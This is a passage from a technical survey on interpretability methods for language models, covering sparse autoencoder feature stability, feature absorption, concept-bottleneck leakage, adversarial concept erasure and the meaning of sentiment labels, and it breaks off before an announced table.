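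Researchers can improve their chances of finding sentiment by choosing a corpus of reviews, writing texts that differ only in sentiment, or ending each text with "positive" or "negative". All of these methods require researchers to know in advance that they are looking for sentiment, and none guarantees that they have found it. A probe that follows Alice instead of sentiment can still have a low loss and produce two neat clusters, so Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed.

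Twenty labelled reviews would usually be enough to show that a probe is following Alice's opinions instead of the sentiment. If her opinions are random, such a probe agrees with the true sentiment about half the time. The chance that it matches at least 18 of the 20 labels is about 1 in 2,500, even if we call its two answers "positive" and "negative" in whichever order fits the labels better.

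## Sparse autoencoders and the stability of learned features

The methods in the previous section search a language model's activations for one direction at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one attribute, such as favourable sentiment or the past tense. Training uses no labels, so this hope rests on sparsity, the requirement that each sum use only a few directions.

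### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the word "Canada", where a language model's activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". This lets a model represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that few concepts are present at once.

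For an activation $x$, an SAE computes

$$z=f(x),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b$$

The dictionary $D$ has $K$ columns, each a direction of length 1. The encoder $f$ produces the code $z$, which has one coefficient per direction, nearly all of them zero. The offset $b$ is the same for every activation. Training adjusts $D$, $f$ and $b$ to bring the rebuilt activation $\hat x$ close to $x$. A feature is a direction together with its coefficient.

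Early SAEs kept the code sparse by setting negative coefficients to zero (the ReLU function) and penalising the sum of the rest. The newer TopK design keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used 4,096 directions for the 768-number activations of Pythia-160M, with 40 active at a time.

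*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Those methods search for the best code for each input separately, which is slow. An SAE's encoder usually just multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies the sparsity rule, which is fast enough for billions of tokens but can miss the best code.

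### What sparsity selects

Sparsity is a structural assumption that can rule out the rotations that make Gaussian codes ambiguous. Suppose a sentiment direction and a formality direction are at right angles, and every activation is a multiple of one or the other. Each activation can then be described with one active feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, every activation needs two active features, so the original directions give a sparser description.

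The sparsest description may still lack the attribute someone wants. Suppose each review's activation is the sum of an opinion direction ("good" or "bad") and a topic direction ("book" or "film"). A dictionary of these four directions reconstructs every activation exactly, using two active features. A dictionary with one direction for each of the four combinations, such as "good book", is the same size and also exact, but uses only one active feature. The second dictionary is sparser, yet it has no feature for sentiment.

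The size of the dictionary limits which descriptions an SAE can use. With ten products instead of two, separate features for opinion and product take up 12 dictionary entries, while features for each combination of the two take up 20. An SAE with 12 entries has to keep opinion separate, but one with 20 can combine it with the product and have one feature active instead of two.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that sparsity also cannot separate features that always occur together. If every favourable review in a corpus were about a book, one direction could represent both "good" and "book".

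### When two runs count as the same

Nelson and colleagues apply statistical identifiability, which compares training runs with one another, to SAEs. Let $f$ and $D$ be the encoder and dictionary from one run, and $f'$ and $D'$ those from another. With unlimited data, the SAE is nearly identifiable if

$$\|f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\|\leq\epsilon_z\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|D-D'\Pi^{\top}\|\leq\epsilon_D$$

for almost every activation. The matrix $\Pi$ reorders the features and may flip their signs, which are the harmless changes here. The definition is informative only if both errors are small.

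It has separate conditions for codes and dictionaries because agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with four directions in the same plane. For instance, these could be

$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(0.894,\,0.447),\quad(0.447,\,0.894)$$

The activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and 0.745 times the sum of the last two. These two codes have no feature in common, but each has two active features and zero error, so a TopK objective does not favour either.

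The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them. The condition that excludes them is a form of near-isometry, meaning that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of a code:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\leq\|Dz\|^2\leq(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives (1, 1, −0.745, −0.745), whose squared length is 3.11. The dictionary maps this difference to zero because both codes reconstruct the same activation, so the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1.

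The classical theory requires near-isometry for every possible set of active features. With 4,096 directions there are more than $10^{96}$ sets of 40, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the combined active features of any two codes that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs meeting this condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct well and the data are varied enough, which means, among other things, that no two features always occur together. While checking the proof by computer, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and strengthened it.

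The theorem guarantees that different runs agree, but Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that it does not guarantee that they recover the features that produced the data.

### A more stable design, on artificial data

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK design. They allowed negative coefficients, so that a direction and its opposite can share one dictionary entry. They added a penalty for departing from near-isometry. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times.

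The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. Similarity is the average cosine between matched directions from two runs. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The artificial data came from a known dictionary of random directions.

| Design | Similarity, artificial | Overlap, artificial | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Error, Pythia |
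|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With near-isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The full design was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but on Pythia the simplest change helped most. It raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from about 23 to 31 shared features out of 40, and each further change lowered the overlap. The five-step encoder reconstructed best, but its directions and active features agreed less between runs than those of the standard design, although the sizes of its coefficients agreed more. Neither version with the penalty beat the standard design on every measure.

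Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck in different solutions. This would be an optimisation error, one of the four kinds of error described earlier. Conditions on the best solutions cannot remove this kind of error.

### Features that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the instability of standard SAEs. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by their encoder directions and once by their dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of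 up to about 46 degrees.

The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. In a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Overlap fell as SAEs grew larger and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

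Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. Their figure is the average similarity of matched features, whereas the 42% is the share of features that pass a threshold, so the two can be compatible. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.8, even though 40% of features had no close counterpart.

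### More data helps, up to a point

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much text an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of features that had the same partner in both pairings, and the percentage that also passed the 0.7 threshold. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

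| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

Reconstruction came close to the reference much sooner. The gap was already modest at 5 million tokens, though only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features matched strictly at that point. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

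These percentages may also overstate how stable SAE features are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, and runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

Much longer training does not remove the disagreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. We would expect this pattern if more data reduced estimation error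 but not identifiability or optimisation error.

The way an SAE enforces sparsity made a large difference. The table below includes HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
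| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

The older ReLU design was by far the most stable but reconstructed worst. JumpReLU reconstructed as well as the denser TopK SAE and had a third as many unstable features, but it used more active features.

### Unstable features in a stable region

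The unstable features matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features and measured the damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for its own. The runs seem to divide the same region into different features, just as rotated Gaussian codes span the same plane with different axes.

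Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial activations of 32 numbers, built from 100 known features. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a crowded plane can be described in many similar ways.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker for GPT-2. Its unstable features have an effective dimension of about 460 out of 768, or 0.6 times that of the whole space, so agreement on the region does little to identify any one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

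A practical remedy was to pool the features of several runs, keep the ones that recurred most often, and briefly train an SAE starting from them. The resulting SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Some of its features became less reproducible again during this final training, so the less stable directions evidently help with reconstruction.

### Splitting and absorption

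Features can also change with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger SAE replace a single general feature in a smaller one. In the review example, a dictionary with enough room can replace the feature for "good" with separate features for "good book", "good film" and so on.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words that start with the letter L, which may fail to activate on "lion" when that word has its own feature.

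*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that a sparsity penalty encourages absorption when one feature implies another. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of a "starts with L" direction and a "lion" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Without absorption, both features are active and their coefficients add up to 2. With full absorption, the "lion" feature points along the sum and is active alone, with a coefficient of 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the penalty is lower with absorption.

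A "favourable" feature could develop similar gaps. If "delicious" had its own feature that included the favourable direction, the "favourable" feature might stay at zero for a restaurant review whose only praise was that word. Someone using the "favourable" feature to find positive reviews would then miss that review.

Absorption is probably not the main reason that runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases with longer training and fewer active features, whereas disagreement decreases. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, more training data did not consistently reduce absorption either.

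### The wrong number of active features

Before training an SAE, researchers have to choose how many features should be active on average. They often treat this as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct number, and that a lower one gives incorrect features.

One experiment used artificial activations made from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with its limit on active latents set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With the limit set to 5, every direction became a mixture of correlated features. These mixtures reconstructed the activations with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The error was lower because a direction that includes part of a correlated feature can partly make up for features the limit leaves out.

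Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. In a smaller experiment with two active features on average, reducing the limit from 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause this. Too high a limit also mixed features, but many of the directions remained correct.

If a corpus contained more praise for comedies than for horror films, an SAE with too low a limit on active features would tend to include some "comedy" in its "favourable" feature. When two concepts are negatively correlated, it would tend to subtract one from the other's feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

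The right number of active features is unknown for real models, but mixing features makes the directions in a dictionary more similar to one another, and researchers can measure this similarity without labels. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the limit on active features fell below about 200. Small sets of features also predicted labelled concepts best when the limit was around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.

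A change that makes features more stable may therefore make them less accurate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, reducing $k$ from 80 to 32 more than halved the share of unstable features. If 32 is too low for GPT-2, this reduction would have made the features more reproducible but less accurate, because mixing correlated features would lower the training loss in every run. The two studies used different language models, so this remains a conjecture.

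### Naming a feature

Even a stable feature is initially identified only by its number in a list. Researchers usually have a language model describe it based on the passages that activate it most. They then test the description by using it to predict whether the feature is active in new passages.

A good score on this test does not show that the feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many features still received descriptions with high scores, presumably because even a random network responds differently to different words. Hardly any of these features recurred across runs, so checking stability revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions.

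In the trained GPT-2, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", but in 11% of those of stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look instead at a feature's effect on the model's output. They calculate directly from the weights which next words the feature makes more likely. For feature 4712 of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B, these words include "positive", "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous".

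Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top words were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few words. About 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures depend on cut-offs that the researchers set at the median of one layer, so they do not measure how many features have a meaning. Tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed that the lists of top words reflect real effects. In at least 88% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature did.

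The list of words that feature 4712 promotes still doesn't show whether the feature represents a review's sentiment, because the feature might be inactive in many favourable reviews. Choosing the best match for sentiment from a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 14 bits of outside information, which could come from labelled reviews.

### Reserving features for labelled concepts

Supplying the labels during training makes it possible to choose the feature in advance. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes an SAE with six places reserved for six labelled types of relation and a large number of free places. Training first works on reconstruction alone for 100 passes through the data, then adds the labels:

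$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{1}\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}+\lambda_{3}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The alignment term trains the SAE to concentrate activity in the reserved feature that matches the label, which fixes both the grouping and the name of each reserved feature. The sparsity term applies only to the free features, which have no labels and so can still split, absorb other features or change between runs. The alignment term also does not prevent a free feature from carrying some of the same information as a reserved one.

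### Learning from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts instead of labels. In one pair, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the description, colour and texture change while the shape and object stay the same. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever the texts have in common, and the autoencoder represents the difference using as few directions as possible.

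Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in formality and a third in both. With the correct directions, pairs in these groups need 1, 1 and 2 active features respectively, or 1.33 on average. Directions rotated by 45 degrees almost always need 2, so sparsity favors the correct ones. If sentiment and formality changed together in every pair, both sets of directions would need 2, and sparsity could not distinguish them.

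Joshi and colleagues prove a general version. If the activations represent concepts linearly and no two concepts always change together, the method recovers the concept directions up to order and scale, given some further conditions, including that the number of concepts that vary does not exceed the number of dimensions. The method does not need labels for which concepts changed in each pair.

The table shows how well the learned features correlated with concept labels in Gemma-2-2B. A score of 1 is a perfect correlation. The ordinary SAE comes from Google's GemmaScope collection.

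| Data | Trained on pairs | Ordinary SAE | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, two concepts | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Truthful answers | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Flattering answers | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusals | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The new method's clearest advantage was on single words with correlated concepts, where ordinary SAEs tend to mix features. On the four sets of longer texts, it beat the ordinary SAE by 0.01 to 0.08, and the labelled probe outperformed both.

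The pairs also contained some supervision, because they came from existing benchmarks that contrast texts on a chosen concept. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers could instead pair texts at random. But two random reviews usually differ in many ways, and pairs that differ in everything do not help separate the concepts.

To steer the gender of the people in generated text, the researchers first had to find the right direction among those the method had learned. They chose the one that correlated best with gender labels on the biographies. Adding it to Gemma's activations produced female pronouns at a lower strength than adding the GemmaScope direction did.

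## What labels leave unsettled

Joshi and colleagues picked their gender direction by its correlation with labels. That works if the label varies independently of everything else and means the same thing throughout the data. Labelled texts often meet neither condition, so a code can match its labels closely without matching the attribute well.

### When most of the positive reviews are about films

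Suppose a labelled set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but 80% of the positive ones are about films and 80% of the negative ones are about books. From the topic alone, a model can give a film review odds of 4 to 1 of being positive. If the review's opinion words are twice as likely in a complaint as in praise, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so the model still predicts "positive", with a probability of 67%. If films and books were equally common in both groups, that probability would be 33%. Every label is correct, and more labels from the same source would only reinforce the model's link between films and praise. If the overlap were complete, as in the earlier example of good books and bad films, the labels could not separate opinion from product at all.

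Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured a similar effect in tweets. They trained a network to predict sentiment, using emojis as labels and deleting them from the text. They then trained a second classifier, the attacker, to predict from the network's internal vectors whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a stand-in for race. The attacker was right 64.5% of the time when all combinations of sentiment and dialect were equally common in the network's training tweets, and 73.5% of the time when sentiment and dialect went together in 80% of them. The attacker's own tweets were balanced, so it could not score well by using sentiment alone.

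The network's accuracy on sentiment rose too, from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because dialect had become a good clue to the label. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the network had become better at recognising sentiment.

One remedy is to balance the data so that the product no longer helps predict sentiment. But researchers can balance only the attributes they have thought of, and even ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. Another remedy is counterfactual data, which pairs each text with one that has the opposite sentiment but otherwise the same content. Such pairs are expensive to write. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) mentions a set of 1,000 Yelp reviews that people had rewritten this way, which is enough for testing but small for training.

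*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) creates the rare combinations automatically. It splits each text's representation into the labeled attribute and the unlabeled attributes that occur with it, then recombines parts from different texts. Nobody has written the recombined texts, so the method relies on texts with similar attributes lying close together in the model's space. How well it can fill gaps in the data is limited by how well it already separates the attributes.

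### Sentiment left in the free code

In a generator with a sentiment code $c$ and a free code $z$, the decoder can still ignore $c$ if $z$ also contains sentiment. The usual remedy is adversarial removal, in which an adversary learns to predict the sentiment from $z$ while the encoder learns to make it fail. Training stops when the adversary does no better than chance.

Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversary's low accuracy during training does not guarantee that the attribute is gone. When they used the method to try to remove dialect from their sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49%. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same tweets, reached 56%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the removal. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leakage but never eliminated it.

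Subramanian and colleagues found a much larger gap for sentiment. They trained a rewriting model with different weights on the adversarial term, then trained a new classifier on the codes it produced.

| Weight on the adversarial term | Adversary's accuracy during training (%) | New classifier's accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 85.2 |

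When the weight rose from 0 to 0.1, the adversary's score fell by 32 points, but the new classifier's did not fall. This is likely because the encoder only has to fool an adversary that is still being trained, which it can do by changing how it stores sentiment without deleting it. If a classifier recovers sentiment, the code must contain it, but a failure doesn't prove that sentiment is absent, because the classifier may be too weak or badly trained.

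Subramanian and colleagues concluded that control does not require removing sentiment from the free code $z$. They dropped the adversary and used back-translation, in which the model rewrites a review to have a different sentiment, then learns to turn its own rewrite back into the original, given the original sentiment. This trains the decoder to override any sentiment left in $z$. Their rewrites were better than those of earlier models, so leftover sentiment need not prevent control, but it does mean that $z$ can't be described as "everything except sentiment".

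Erasure methods have since improved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of new classifiers to nearly chance in some configurations, and the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation. The discarded dimensions may also hold other useful information, so *MANCE* (2026) compares erasure methods at equal levels of damage to other concepts. It still uses Elazar and Goldberg's test of training a new classifier.

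Even that test can miss a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that a linear probe can barely detect a concept overall even when the concept is readable within each class of the main task. The parity code from the four-word corpus is an extreme case. It predicts sentiment no better than chance across all reviews, but perfectly among book reviews alone.

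Finished text can also leak information. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave five leading language models a secret word and told them to keep it out of their writing. The word never appeared, but the topics, settings and imagery revealed it, and a guesser's accuracy reached 79%. When told to actively hide the word, the models steered away from it, which was also detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret. The experiment is only a parallel, since these models had no separate code for the secret, but it suggests that a single piece of information can enter a text in many ways.

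### Extra information in the labelled code

Information also leaks the other way, from the rest of the text into the labelled code. Researchers have studied this mostly in concept-bottleneck models, which first predict a set of labelled concepts and then use only those predictions for their main task. A doctor using such a model could see, for example, that a diagnosis is based on "increased tremors".

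Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a bottleneck model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels would have been the same for every image and accuracy should have been 50%. The model reached 69%, although its concept predictor had never been trained on the odd-even task. The predictor's output was a probability, and small differences in how unlike a 4 each digit looked gave the model considerable information about which digit it was.

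A sentiment code with continuous values can also carry information about the product being reviewed. If it gives enthusiastic film reviews 0.99 and enthusiastic book reviews 0.90, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies both correctly, but the exact value still distinguishes films from books. Rounding a single code to 0 or 1 helps by limiting it to one bit, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts together captured more about the images than they had expected.

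Leakage gets worse when the labelled concepts are not enough for the task. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had room for only two, both labelled. They scored predictions with the same kind of measure that *AxBench* used for detection, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting the answer from the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, while predicting it from the trained bottleneck scored 0.999. Each labelled code had picked up information about the missing concept, which could be predicted from either code with a score of about 0.75.

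High accuracy therefore does not rule out leakage and may result from it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept called "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the images, and retraining. In this and a companion test, one design showed no sign of leakage, while another, which passes continuous concept values to its final layer, leaked strongly.

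The same risk exists in language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 33,000 labelled concepts. Training it to predict words well can make the concepts' activations encode more than the labels cover. During training, its developers therefore sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, which contain nothing extra. They also penalised correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but this penalty is linear, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, if sentiment is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and an unlabelled code stores its strength regardless of sign, the two have zero correlation even though sentiment completely determines the code.

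Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that labelled concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only these will be inaccurate. With labels for 22 visual concepts, a bird classifier without leakage identified 48% of species correctly. A classifier with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73%, predicted the labelled concepts about as well, and still improved when a person corrected its concepts. Corrections worked because an extra training term rewarded correct answers after the researchers set every labelled concept to its true value. Some leaky models trained without this term hardly responded to corrections.

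This is a good defence of free codes, which a text generator needs anyway for subject and wording, but it does not justify leaving sentiment in the free code. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign only if information about a concept is in the part that an intervention changes, and a second copy of sentiment in the free code breaks that condition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly accepts leakage about the task as sometimes useful but calls leakage between concepts "always undesirable".

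### The codes nobody labelled

Labelling sentiment does little to determine the rest of the code. Suppose $c$ is sentiment, with a label for every text, and $z$ has two independent Gaussian coordinates, formality and length. Rotating $z$ does not change $c$, so the rotated code fits the texts and the labels equally well. A rotation of ten coordinates has 45 free angles, and labelling one coordinate still leaves 36 for the other nine.

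The rotation can even depend on the sentiment:

$$z'=R_c\,z$$

For either value of $c$, the rotated $z'$ has the same bell-curve distribution as $z$, so it is still independent of $c$. Suppose $R_c$ leaves $z$ unchanged for positive reviews and rotates it by 90 degrees for negative ones. A formal complaint of average length, with $z=(1,0)$, then has $z'=(0,1)$. Switching $c$ to "positive" while holding $z'$ fixed gives praise that is longer than average but not formal. Even though every review is labeled and $c$ predicts sentiment perfectly, changing $c$ also changes length and formality. Hu and colleagues' independence term does not rule this out, because an encoder can recover $z'$ from a text as easily as $z$.

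Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether an unlabelled code would learn a missing concept. They added one such code to a bottleneck with two labelled concepts, leaving room for the third. Across runs, the code predicted the missing concept with a score of 0.4 ± 0.4. Some of this spread may come from label swapping, since a score near 0 means that the code tracks the concept with its values reversed. The code also sometimes held information about the labelled concepts.

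The unlabelled remainder is far larger in Steerling-8B. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model learned about 100,000 concepts without labels, three times as many as the labelled ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports coherence scores that centre on 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for unlabelled ones. The two ranges of scores overlap a lot, so many unlabelled concepts score as high as labelled ones. But coherence within one model is not evidence that another training run would find the same concepts. The labelled concepts keep their meaning between runs because the developers fixed the list in advance.

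The best ways to address this are to label more attributes, even coarsely, or to add structural assumptions about the unlabeled ones. Joshi and colleagues' method of learning from pairs of texts makes such assumptions. Its steering directions also worked on kinds of text that differed from the training data, where directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

### What a sentiment label measures

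A code trained on star ratings, emojis or a word list learns whatever that source records. Subramanian and colleagues complain that the standard benchmarks, which label single sentences by star rating, are noisy. Elazar and Goldberg, who used emojis as labels, read the tweets their network got wrong and found that many were ambiguous. One was "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy", which was labeled negative because of its emoji.

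A review's overall sentiment combines several judgements, even when it is clearly positive or negative. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of Yelp reviews from 248 narrower concepts, including "overpriced". Deleting that concept changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. In one of these reviews, the customer loved the lobster tails but objected to the bill. Sun and colleagues suggest that users may want to remove price because what counts as expensive varies between people and places, but someone choosing a restaurant on a budget would want to keep it. Both could call the result "sentiment", and the labels don't determine whether price should count towards it.

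The same procedure can also produce much better codes on one corpus than on another. Samanta, Agarwal and Ganguly (2020), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Controlled Text Generation*, trained one coordinate of a VAE on sentiment labels. Its correlation with the labels was 0.72 on Yelp restaurant reviews and 0.42 on Amazon product reviews. When used alone to classify test reviews, it was right 85% of the time on Yelp and 64% on Amazon. The next best coordinate on Amazon was right 58% of the time.

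Samanta and colleagues labeled their film reviews with an automatic tagger. According to a classifier, the model reversed the sentiment of 86% of them. But when the researchers moved the sentiment coordinate through 20 levels, from most negative to most positive, the scores from a separate tool, which rates sentiment from 0 to 1, did not change significantly. The two tools evidently measured different things, or one of them worked badly on generated text, so the classifier's result alone was not enough to show that the model controlled sentiment.

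The most practical response is to use several sources of labels and check where they disagree. This can expose an unreliable source, but someone still has to choose which meaning of "sentiment" the code should have.

### Whether content and sentiment can come apart

Samanta and colleagues object more fundamentally that using separate codes for content and sentiment ignores how the two depend on each other, so changing only the sentiment code tends to produce badly formed sentences or lose the content. Subramanian and colleagues define content as "anything in x which does not depend on the attributes", where $x$ is the text, and their own examples suggest how little that can leave. In one, an annoyed message describes a speeding ticket outside the office, which is both the content of the message and the reason for the annoyance. When asked to make the message relaxed, their model replaced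 the ticket with a haircut and a foot massage.

Samanta and colleagues' solution uses two layers of latent code. The lower layer is an ordinary sentence code that mixes sentiment with everything else. A reversible network turns it into an upper layer of independent coordinates, and the labels tie one of these to sentiment. To edit a sentence, the model changes that coordinate, runs the network backwards and decodes the resulting lower code, so the wording can adapt to the new sentiment. Replacing the reversible network with two ordinary ones cut the accuracy of generated Yelp sentences from 95% to 62%.

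This handles dependence in wording, which Yan and colleagues also modelled, but not dependence between the attributes themselves. The upper layer still treats sentiment as independent of everything else. That assumption is false if, for example, people rarely praise speeding tickets, and a network between the layers cannot correct it.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erasure while gradually increasing the dependence between the erased concept and one part of the content. The concept stayed unreadable throughout, and the independent parts of the content were preserved almost perfectly. The dependent part degraded as the dependence grew, and keeping all of it would have made the concept readable again. Erasing a concept therefore also removes the information it shares with the content.

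### Information that is present and information that is used

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model does not use the feature at all, and that probes have recovered information from randomised representations. The same caution applies to probes trained without labels.

Sun and colleagues' text generator separates the two questions. They added a layer to Llama 3 8B with one neuron for each label and a free part. In one version, adversarial training removed the label's information from the free part. To test whether the label neurons controlled the text, they set one to a high value, generated text without a prompt, and had a classifier check whether the text matched that neuron's label. The table gives percentages.

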